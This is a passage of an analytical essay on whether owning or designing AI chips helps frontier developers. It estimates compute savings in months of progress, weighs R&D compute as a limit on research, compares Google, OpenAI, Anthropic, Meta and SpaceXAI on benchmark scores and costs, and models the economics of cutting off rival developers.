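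Algorithmic progress adds to this growth. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts models and tests on a single scale, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to about a sixth each year. If the two growth rates multiply, effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) grows about 24-fold a year. The same saving then brings progress forward by fewer months, because progress without it is faster.

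| Saving | Compute for the same money | Months of compute growth (4× a year) | Months of combined progress (24× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11× | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 1.43× | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 44% | 1.79× | 5.0 | 2.2 |

*Calculated from the formula above.*

The table's figures are closer to upper limits than forecasts. Ironwood's peak speed is about 10 percent below the GB200's, which reduces the compute multiple from 1.79 to 1.61 and the time gained from 2.2 months to 1.8. Compared with Nvidia's newer Rubin at ordinary speeds, Google's saving is only about 16 percent, or three weeks of combined progress. A new chip also provides only part of a developer's computing capacity. OpenAI's next goal for Jalapeño, 100 megawatts, is about 5 percent of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Even if Jalapeño saved as much as Ironwood does for Google, OpenAI would gain less than a week of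 compute growth.

The calculation also assumes that the developer spends the whole saving on compute and can find the chips and power, which is doubtful in late 2026. In an August analysis listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Campbell Hutcheson used Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. If a developer can already pay for every chip it can get, a lower price saves it money but doesn't get it more chips.

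The two growth rates are also not fully independent, because some methods help much more at a large scale. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought gives an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the better model, so the new methods look about three times as efficient. But if the company used the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the old methods might match the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5. The rest of the apparent gain came from training at a larger scale. Davidson expects the difference to be small in practice because companies probably measure their progress every few months. If there is a difference, extra compute is worth slightly more than the last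 column shows.

### Faster growth and earlier delivery

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. If a developer's own chips improved by 40 percent a year instead, its compute would grow about 4.3-fold a year rather than fourfold on the same budget, and after five years it would have 45 percent more compute than otherwise. A 30 percent saving would provide about the same gain immediately, but the lead from faster improvement would continue to grow.

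Google's history gives little reason to expect a developer's cost advantage to keep growing. Its TPUs fell behind Nvidia's GPUs for years before Ironwood nearly caught up, and Nvidia's Rubin has since eroded Ironwood's cost advantage. A steady percentage saving is more plausible, but it wouldn't make the developer's compute grow faster.

Early delivery can increase a developer's compute as much as a large discount. If its compute grows fourfold a year, getting all its chips three months early gives it 4^(3/12), or 1.41, times as much compute as planned on any given day. A 30 percent saving gives it 1.43 times as much for the same budget. A three-month delay to the whole fleet would roughly cancel a 30 percent saving for as long as the delay lasted.

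Few developers would run their whole fleet on a new chip, but even with a smaller share, a delay can set a developer back further than success would move it ahead. Suppose a developer plans to run a fifth of its fleet on its own chip and expects to save 44 percent on that part. If the chip works as planned, the developer saves about 9 percent of its budget, worth 0.8 months of compute growth. If the chip is late and the developer has no replacements, it loses 20 percent of its compute, a setback of 1.9 months. The project can still pay off, because the saving lasts for the life of the chips, while the setback ends when they arrive.

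### One developer's gain and the field's

A cost saving that puts one developer ahead may not speed up progress across the field. Suppose the world's memory supply allows ten million AI chips a year, and one developer buys a million of them. If its cost per chip falls by 44 percent, the same budget would buy 1.79 million, but the additional 790,000 have to come from other buyers. Competition for the chips will also raise the price of memory, so part of the saving will go to the memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

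Whether the frontier moves faster depends on who would otherwise have used the chips. If rival frontier developers would have used them, one company speeds up and the others slow down. If the chips would have run a video recommendation system, frontier developers as a group gain compute, even though the world's total is unchanged. A lot of compute outside frontier AI could still be redirected this way. By Epoch AI's estimate, the five frontier developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent.

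This reserve won't last long at recent growth rates. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's quadrupled. Epoch AI calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 percent of the stock and these relative growth rates continued, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as world production. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, well below OpenAI's fourfold growth.

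A developer's control over its chips therefore affects the field's pace mainly if it increases production or gets more computing power from each stack of memory. These gains will matter more once frontier developers are using most of the existing supply.

### How much of today's progress comes from compute

Researchers disagree about how much of AI's recent progress came from more compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) calls growth in compute the key to progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, can see data that outsiders can't. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that algorithmic progress has contributed most to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Yet he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

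The two views are easier to reconcile if most compute goes to something other than the final training run. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That limit is only about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

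A training run of 10²⁶ operations uses only a small part of the computing Anthropic's fleet can do in a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts that fleet at about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 30 percent utilization, it could finish the run in a little over three days. The rest of the year's computing went to experiments, other models and customers.

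OpenAI's spending follows the same pattern. Its research and development (R&D) compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and was on course for about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Yet GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch AI found that final runs were also a small share of R&D compute at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Frontier companies have to try many ideas to learn which ones work.

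Serving customers uses much of what remains. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. If an inference chip cut the cost of all OpenAI's inference by 44 percent and the company spent the savings on research, its research compute would rise by 44 percent, or about three months of growth. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. OpenAI would therefore be tempted to use the cheaper chips to serve more customers, and research would benefit only later, through higher revenue.

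The falling price of a given level of performance is another way to measure hardware's contribution. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year. If chips account for a 1.3-fold improvement, everything else contributes tenfold. A 44 percent hardware saving equals 2.7 months of this decline, similar to the estimate from effective compute. The 13-fold rate is an average, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the benchmark and performance level.

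New data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, leave open how much compute contributes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes how well 13 OpenAI models predicted the company's own code, and finds that prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A forum user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of research and unused compute at once. If so, a good part of the jump came from compute that OpenAI already had but couldn't use productively, and more chips in 2025 would not have helped much.

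### Compute as a limit on experiments

Even if algorithmic progress matters most, cheaper compute may still matter, mainly because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. A team with a hundred ideas and enough chips to test ten learns about only ten of them, however quickly it can write code.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

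research speed ∝ labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If a developer doubles its labor, including work done by AI, research goes 1.46 times as fast with compute unchanged and twice as fast if compute also doubles. A 44 percent saving on compute that raises R&D compute 1.79-fold makes research about 30 percent faster, and a 30 percent saving makes it 17 percent faster.

How much this is worth depends on whether improvements get harder to find. If they don't, the 30 percent speedup lasts as long as the developer's compute advantage, and the developer gains about two months of combined progress every year on top of the initial 2.2 months. A cheaper chip would then raise the growth rate after all. If they do, the speedup fades. Researchers describe this with r, the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research inputs. With r at 1, a 30 percent increase in inputs eventually leaves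 efficiency 30 percent higher, which adds one month in total.

Rough arithmetic supports the smaller figure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at about twice their pace over the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so it rose nearly sixfold between the middle of the earlier period and the middle of the later one. If R&D compute grew at the same rate, Greenblatt's formula predicts a 2.2-fold speedup from compute alone. Anthropic also hired people and used much better AI, yet the total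 speedup was only about twofold. Rising research difficulty would explain the gap, but METR's range is too wide to prove it.

METR estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli replies that a developer whose researchers become more productive will also give them more compute, and that METR credits AI with the effect of both. If Anthropic raised R&D compute in proportion, AI caused 44 percent of the acceleration and compute caused 36 percent. Tadepalli infers that increase in compute from Anthropic's incentives. He also assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same, which is unlikely during a shortage, and AI's share would be larger if the price rose. But his argument has some support from an Anthropic researcher, who told METR that work was now limited by ideas and compute and no longer by writing code.

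The dispute matters to Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI assistance caused the acceleration at all. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have scaled up the same kind of training a year later. On this reading, its recent record contains little information about whether compute or labor limits research.

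Davidson draws a narrower conclusion in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labor hardly helps unless compute grows faster too. But this evidence doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speedup at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

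Another reply is that researchers can run smaller experiments. This works for methods that help equally at every scale, but others would show little benefit in a small test. In Davidson's hypothetical example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each token, improves efficiency by 10 percent in a run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. A team that could afford only the small run might drop the idea. Cheap compute is probably most valuable for tests between these sizes, which are too expensive to run for every idea.

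Proposals to slow AI down give a rough idea of how compute affects progress, because they estimate the effect of having less of it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping research on capabilities at 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves itself so quickly that progress keeps accelerating. In their example, an uncapped company spends 64 percent of its compute on such research, so the cap cuts its research compute by a factor of 4.3. At 24-fold growth a year, a cut of that size would cause a delay of only five and a half months. The one-year estimate makes sense if compute also limits the search for better methods. Larsen and Dean call their estimate rough, and nobody has tried such a cap.

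### Three feedback loops with different delays

AI can also increase the amount of compute. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe three feedback loops, in which AI improves the software used to build AI, improves chip technology (chip designs and manufacturing methods), or expands chip production by helping to build and run more factories. They argue that each loop could make AI progress accelerate, and that the two hardware loops could still do so if software stopped improving.

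| What AI improves | Delay before the benefit | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Weeks to months | Experiments and training runs |
| Chip technology | At least 26 months for a new chip | Fabrication, testing and waiting for volume |
| Chip production | About 28 to 48 months for a new factory | Construction, EUV machines and yield |

*The software delay is approximate. The others use the illustrative chip schedule and the factory dates given earlier.*

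The minimum of 26 months assumes that AI completes the design instantly. A developer can work on several generations of chips at once and release one every year, as Nvidia does, but each generation is still designed with the AI available when work on it begins. If effective compute grew 24-fold a year, it would increase almost a thousandfold in 26 months, so the AI that designed a chip would be long out of date by the time the chip was in wide use.

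Some hardware improvements arrive sooner, within weeks or months. AI can write faster code for chips already in data centers, as OpenAI's models did for Jalapeño, and engineers can change a running factory's settings to raise its yield. These gains are limited, because code cannot push a chip past its peak speed and yield cannot exceed 100 percent.

Because of the long delays, the hardware loops are a poor reason to expect faster progress in 2027. They matter more if the software loop slows down, for example because researchers run out of compute for experiments. New chips would then relieve the shortage, and a country or company that had started building factories early would benefit first.

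### Whether one owner would shorten the loops

A developer could own the factories where its AI is used, or it could sell its AI to TSMC, Nvidia and the memory makers. Owning the factories is worth more than selling the AI only if it speeds up the feedback loop in which AI improves chip production and the resulting compute improves AI.

Controlling chip design and fabrication makes little difference to software progress, because a model can improve training code whether the chips belong to the developer or to Amazon. The developer does need detailed knowledge of the hardware, but Anthropic got that for Trainium by working with Amazon's chip unit.

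Ownership has a clearer benefit in chip design, because a developer can use its newest model before releasing it. Suppose the best AI on the market doubles the speed of design and an unreleased model makes it 2.5 times as fast. With the unreleased model, design takes about 9 months instead of 11, and the whole project takes 35 months instead of 37. The developer also learns directly from its own engineers' mistakes. But it can get both benefits without owning a factory, by using an in-house design team and a partner such as Broadcom.

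In manufacturing, the best argument for common ownership is that it avoids having to share secret data with another company. TSMC's engineers have decades of data on what goes wrong with wafers, and they may not want to share it with an AI developer that is also helping a competitor. A developer that owns its factory can give its model all of the factory's data and let the model choose the next experiment. Terafab would make this possible for SpaceX and Tesla, although a new factory starts with almost no data.

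TSMC can avoid this problem by running a model on its own computers, which keeps the data inside the company. If no developer of closed models accepts those terms, TSMC can use an open-weight model. In December, the best of these were only about three months behind the best closed models. That lag is short compared with the years a new owner needs to build a factory and raise its yield to TSMC's level.

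Selling AI to chipmakers also affects far more chips. At the end of 2025, TSMC was making about 1.6 million 3-nanometer wafers a year. A 5 percent increase in its yield would add as many working dies each year as 80,000 more wafers, which a new factory processing 40,000 wafers a month would take two months to produce.

The benefit could be even greater in memory, the scarcest component. If AI helped SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron get 10 percent more working stacks from their existing lines, chipmakers could build up to 10 percent more AI chips, provided they had enough logic dies and packaging. With world compute tripling every year, a 10 percent increase equals about one month of growth for the whole field. No frontier developer owns a memory maker, so for now a developer can get this gain only by selling or licensing AI to one.

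## Comparing chip control with position at the frontier

Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest-scoring models so far, and both rent nearly all their chips. If control over chips gave developers a large advantage, the developers with the most control should have the best models instead.

| Developer | Level of control | Compute used, December 2025 (millions of H100e, 90% interval) | Best score, September 2026 | Newer model |
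|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents; first own chip due in late 2026 | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 162 | GPT-6.2 Astra (about 174) |
| Google DeepMind | Owns and designs | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 157 | Gemini 4 |
| Anthropic | Rents; has begun to design | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 162 | Claude Fable 5.2 (174) |
| Meta | Owns and designs, but relies mostly on Nvidia | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 155 | Muse Wonder |
| SpaceXAI | Owns; factory planned | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 156 | Grok 4.7 |

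*Compute and scores from Epoch AI. The two scores in the last column date from November 2026.*

The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI scales it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a gap of 5 points equals about four months of progress. Most scores have a 90 percent interval several points wide, and developers can tune their models to popular benchmarks, so a difference of a point or two means little. All five companies have released newer models since September, so the November scores can't be compared with the September ones.

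The compute estimates are rough too. Epoch AI notes that only OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity over time. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for Anthropic relied partly on an internal OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts and OpenAI at 1.9. OpenAI probably used more compute than Anthropic, but Google DeepMind could have been well ahead of OpenAI or well behind it.

### Owning chips and using them

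Google owns far more compute than any other company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's fleet at about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, with almost 4 million of these coming from Google's own TPUs. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* also puts Google's share at about a quarter, measured against all AI compute sold since 2022, and attributes around three quarters of that share to TPUs. The other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia GPUs.

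These figures compare chips by peak speed on 8-bit numbers. They exclude differences in memory and software, as Epoch AI points out, so they are only a rough guide to how much work each fleet can do.

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, used less than a third of the compute Google owned. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to other companies and runs Gemini for business customers. Search and advertising use part of the rest, and some chips were too new to be running by the end of the year. Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but Google DeepMind probably used slightly less than OpenAI did.

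Meta's position is similar. It owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, but its frontier lab used only about 1 million, because Meta also needs chips to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute that they don't have to share with a search engine or a social network.

In the spring of 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent its competitor Anthropic the whole of its Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone was about half of the computing capacity SpaceXAI had used in December. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying well above the usual price. Anthropic can afford to because its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A developer whose models sell well can earn more from a chip than the chip's owner can, and the owner may then prefer to rent it out.

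Owning chips therefore lets the parent company choose how to use them, but doesn't guarantee that its AI researchers will get them.

### Google's position since 2023

Of the five developers, only Google trains its leading models mainly on chips it designed. OpenAI's first chip is only now reaching data centers, Anthropic has no chip of its own, and SpaceXAI trains on Nvidia GPUs. Google's record over time is therefore better evidence about in-house design than a ranking of the five developers.

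| Date | Google's best model | Best rival model |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PaLM 2-L (115) | GPT-4 (126) |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (127) | GPT-4o (129) |
| December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (135) | o1 (143) |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (145) | o1 (143) |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (153) | GPT-5 Pro (150) |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (155) | GPT-5.3 Codex (156) |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash (157) | Claude Fable 5 (162) |

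*ECI scores from Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026. Epoch AI recalculates all scores as it adds results, so they can shift by a point or so.*

Google had been using TPUs for seven years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but its language models were still behind OpenAI's. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, held the top score for about a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI.

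Google first took the lead in March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then lost it to OpenAI's o3 about two weeks later. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of 147 models at its release that November (Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*) and held the lead for about three weeks. Google trained it entirely on TPUs, which Patel and colleagues took as proof of the chips' quality. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second at its release in February 2026 (Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*).

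Google then fell further behind. It had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but was still testing it in July (Shao, 2026). In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among AI developers on its index of model intelligence, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and two Chinese companies.

Kan, Brookhart and colleagues gave the most pessimistic assessment in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (August 2026). They wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier developer and that its odds of catching up had "dropped to zero". They also thought Meta and SpaceXAI would probably both have better models than Google by the end of the year.

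The first of these forecasts now looks much too confident. Google released the Gemini 4 models in the fall. A Google chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) gives Carbon 60 points and Neon, another Gemini 4 model, 61 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had shared the top score in September, has 57 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Artificial Analysis often revises its index, and an earlier version gave Astra 53. The three scores are comparable only if they come from the same version, which they probably do, since all are from November or later.

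Gemini 4 also did well on some individual tests. In the ranking for professional spreadsheet work in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Gemini 4 Argon came first with 38.3 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 30.3 percent.

By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had moved ahead again. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it second, presumably behind Claude Fable 5.2. Google is therefore probably third, at most a few months behind.

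The TPU let Google train a leading model without paying Nvidia's margin, but it doesn't explain why Google's position rose and fell so quickly. Google's chips improved with every generation, including in 2026, when its models were falling in the rankings. Leads at the frontier are also much shorter than the life of a chip design. Since February 2024, the top ECI score has changed hands 17 times, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks (The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*).

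OpenAI had a similar problem on Nvidia chips. According to Patel and colleagues, it did not complete a full-scale pretraining run for a widely released new frontier model between May 2024 and November 2025. Kan and colleagues write that it has since solved the problem. There is no evidence that it did so by changing chips.

Kan and colleagues blame Google's decline on slow management, the loss of researchers and the way it divided its compute. Many of those researchers specialized in reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models. In August, Google also lost Jeff Dean, who started the TPU program and helped lead Gemini.

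How Google divides its compute is the part of this explanation most closely tied to chip control. Kan and colleagues estimate that Google is selling Anthropic more than a fifth of the TPUs it will ship between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027, in addition to the TPUs Anthropic rents. Meanwhile, Google told investors that its own supply of compute remained tight. Shao cites a Wall Street Journal report that changes to the large Pro models take more computing than changes to the smaller Flash models, so fewer teams can try out ideas at the same time. A shortage of compute may therefore have held back Gemini, even though Google owns more AI chips than any other company.

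Google would have had more chips for Gemini if it had sold fewer, so its sales partly caused the shortage. Selling them was a reasonable business decision, but Google's record therefore shows how a company with several businesses uses its chips. A company that only developed frontier models might have used the same TPUs differently.

### Leaders that rent from chip designers

This history could mean that control over chips matters little. The best example is OpenAI, which developed ten of the 13 reasoning models that set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026. Google developed two and Anthropic one. During that time, OpenAI used no chips of its own and got most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, mainly as Nvidia GPUs.

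Some developers may instead lead because their suppliers are integrated. Anthropic is a good example. At the end of 2025, one Amazon campus in Indiana provided it with about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 chips, roughly 40 percent of all its compute, and it used TPUs and more Trainium chips elsewhere. Patel and colleagues considered Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 the two best models in November 2025. Their developers, Anthropic and Google, relied mostly on TPUs and Trainium for training and inference.

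On this reading, Google and Amazon's years of work on chips helped Anthropic, which avoided most of the cost and risk. OpenAI fits this reading less well. Its best models did not need the TPU, and it gained from the chip mainly by using it to bargain with Nvidia. That bargaining may have saved OpenAI up to 30 percent.

On either reading, a developer can reach the frontier without designing its own chips. The readings disagree about what Anthropic would lose if it had to pay Nvidia's full price for all its compute. If integrated suppliers matter, their advantage should appear first in the cost of running models and only later in their quality. Prices, usage limits and profit margins are therefore better evidence of this advantage than benchmark scores.

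### Prices, usage limits and margins

Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra, but planned to double the price on December 1. Prices per token are also hard to compare across developers, because some models use many more tokens than others for the same task. Willison reproduces a better measure from Artificial Analysis, the total cost of running its whole index on each model.

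| Model | Developer's chips | Cost to run the index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Own design | $2,407 at the launch price, about $4,800 after it doubles |
| Grok 4.7 | Owned GPUs | $4,967 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rented | $5,324 |
| Muse Wonder | Mostly owned GPUs | $5,733 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Rented | $13,129 |

*Costs from Artificial Analysis, as reproduced by Willison. The doubled price is calculated.*

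At the full price, Argon is only about 10 percent cheaper to run than GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 costs about two and a half times as much as Astra, even though the two models tied on the index in September and Anthropic and OpenAI both rent their chips. Most of the price difference between Fable and Astra must therefore come from something other than chip ownership, such as model size, token use or the profit the developer wants.

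Google doesn't have a price advantage in smaller models either. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheapest model in its new family, costs 15 times as much per token as Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna, although Google may have built it for harder work.

Gemini 3.8 Flash is better evidence for a Google cost advantage. Shao reports that it completed about 74 percent of its runs on DeepSWE, a test of changes to existing software, at an average cost of $2.36 a task. Claude Opus 5 had the same success rate at $11.84. But Flash is a small model, and small models are cheaper to run on any chip. Google could also be accepting a lower margin to win customers.

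AI developers limit usage whether they own their chips or rent them. Google limits free use of Gemini 3.5 Flash with a compute allowance that refreshes every five hours and a weekly maximum, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*. In its consumer apps, it offers Gemini 4 Carbon only to subscribers on its most expensive plan. Anthropic added weekly limits for Claude subscribers in August 2025, on top of limits that reset every five hours. Both companies have more demand than they can serve at current prices.

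Google serves many users. Outside developers' use of its models grew from 10 billion to 16 billion tokens a minute in the first quarter of 2026, and to 22 billion in the second. Kan and colleagues point out that quarterly growth slowed from 60 to 38 percent while Gemini was falling behind. Weaker models may have put customers off, but Google's shortage of compute could also have limited growth.

Gross margins would be the best evidence, since a developer with cheaper chips should keep more of each dollar of revenue. Google doesn't report a separate margin for Gemini. Anthropic's spending on compute was 48 percent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but that includes research and training, so it is weak evidence of what each answer costs to produce.

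The clearest financial benefit of Google's chips is in its cloud business. Kan and colleagues report that cloud revenue grew 82 percent in the second quarter and expect operating margins in the middle to high thirties percent. Margins on complete TPU systems are in the low thirties. They forecast that Google Cloud will have annual revenue of $73 billion from other companies' AI work by the end of 2027, plus $120 billion of TPU sales. Gemini's revenue was running at only $12 billion a year in mid-2026. The forecasts depend on customers like Anthropic being able to pay.

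If the forecasts are roughly right, control over chip design is very profitable for Google, mostly because other companies want the chips. This supports the view that chip control raises profits before it improves models. Google could use the profits to improve DeepMind's models, but it could also build more data centers for Anthropic or return the money to shareholders.

### What five companies can show

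Five developers are too few for a convincing statistical test. If owning chips had no effect on model quality, and every ranking of the five were equally likely, the two that rent would still take the top two places one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two companies out of five. Even that ranking, the strongest possible result in favor of renting, would therefore be weak evidence that renting was better.

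The likely effect of Google's chips is also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The 44 percent saving that SemiAnalysis estimated for Ironwood is equivalent to at most 2.2 months of combined progress in chips and algorithms, or about 2.6 ECI points at a rate of 14 points a year. The 90 percent interval for Gemini 3.7 Flash alone is 4.5 points wide. Google could therefore be getting the full benefit that cost estimates predict without it being detectable in the rankings.

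The same conversion gives a rough estimate of how far each developer should trail OpenAI based on compute alone. SpaceXAI used about a third as much compute as OpenAI in December 2025, which should put it 4.6 points behind. In September it was 5.6 points behind. Google should have been less than half a point behind, but it was 4.6 points behind. Anthropic should have been 1.7 points behind, but it was slightly ahead. A shortage of compute could therefore explain most of SpaceXAI's gap, but not Google's or Anthropic's position unless the estimates of their compute are badly wrong.

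Research choices are the best-supported alternative explanation for a developer's position at the frontier. OpenAI's November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129, and its reasoning model o1 scored 143 less than a month later. This 14-point gain is about as much as the frontier now advances in a year, and it came from a new way of training and using models. China's DeepSeek used a similar method for R1, released in January 2025. R1 scored about four points more than Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, although DeepSeek had far fewer chips than Google.

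The effect of talent is hard to separate from that of research choices, since researchers make those choices. The departures from Google coincided with its decline, but some people may have left because Gemini was already falling behind. In 2025, Meta offered researchers very large pay packages and promised them as much compute as any competitor had. A year later, its models had improved a lot but still trailed the leaders by several months. Evidently, money and chips either take time to produce results or are not enough on their own.

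Capital affects both chip control and model quality. Google and Meta could afford chip programs because their advertising businesses earned huge profits, and the same profits pay for researchers and data centers. A good model from either company could therefore be a result of its wealth rather than its control of chips. Google's data, which includes YouTube and a copy of much of the web, could also explain some of Gemini's quality, but nobody outside the company can measure how much.

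The comparison also depends on which companies it includes. Amazon and Microsoft own and design chips too, and neither has a model at the top of the rankings, so adding them would make chip control look less useful. But they have put much of their effort into supplying other developers, and Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute their own model teams use.

Success can also lead to chip control. OpenAI and Anthropic started designing chips after their models had brought in enough revenue and investment to pay for it, and the same money paid for their growth in compute. If both have large fleets of their own chips by 2029 and still lead, a comparison of developers will seem to show that chip control produces the best models, even if both would have led without it. Comparing the cost of running the same OpenAI model on Jalapeño and on rented GPUs would give better evidence, because the researchers,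 data and model would be the same.

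## Judging whether chip control concentrates AI in fewer firms

Control over chips could affect how many developers can afford to compete, even though it has not decided which one leads. A chip program favors large companies, which can spread its fixed costs over more chips. A $1 billion design adds $1,000 to the cost of each chip in a fleet of a million. In a fleet of 50,000 it adds $20,000, which is close to the full price SemiAnalysis expected Anthropic to pay for a finished Ironwood TPU. A factory costs far more than a design. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in 2025, as Akimitsu notes, that economies of scale in compute, data and talent already push the market for large models toward a few firms.

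Savings on chips can also compound. Suppose a unit of compute costs $1 and earns $2 the following year, and developers spend all their revenue on more compute. A developer paying full price doubles its compute every year. One paying 30 percent less multiplies its compute by 2.86 every year, and after three years it has 2.9 times as much as a rival that started with the same amount. Outside financing narrows the gap, because a developer that can borrow or sell shares doesn't have to wait for revenue. The example also assumes that there are always customers for the extra compute and that there are chips to buy.

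In a shortage, a company can exclude a competitor without refusing to sell it anything. Memory makers had allotted much of their 2027 output by August 2026, so a new developer that raises its money in 2027 may find little left to buy.

### When cutting off a rival pays

Foreclosure is a more deliberate way to exclude a rival. A company that both supplies compute and trains models has to compare what it would gain and lose by cutting a rival off:

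gain = L × d × p

loss = chip profit given up + s × rival's lost profit

L is the revenue the rival loses, d is the share of it that moves to the supplier's own models, and p is the supplier's profit per dollar of that revenue. The chip profit given up is what the supplier earned from the rival minus what it can earn by using the same chips elsewhere. If the supplier owns part of the rival, s is the fraction it owns.

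Suppose the rival has revenue of $100 billion a year and gets 30 percent of its compute from the supplier, which earns $10 billion a year on those chips. Suppose also that a quarter of any revenue the rival loses moves to the supplier's models, and that both companies make 40 cents of profit per dollar of revenue.

| Billions of dollars a year | Chips plentiful | Chips scarce | Chips scarce, supplier owns 15% of the rival |
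|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's lost revenue | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Supplier's gain | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Chip profit given up | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Loss on shares in the rival | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Net result | −4.5 | +2.0 | +0.2 |

*Invented example.*

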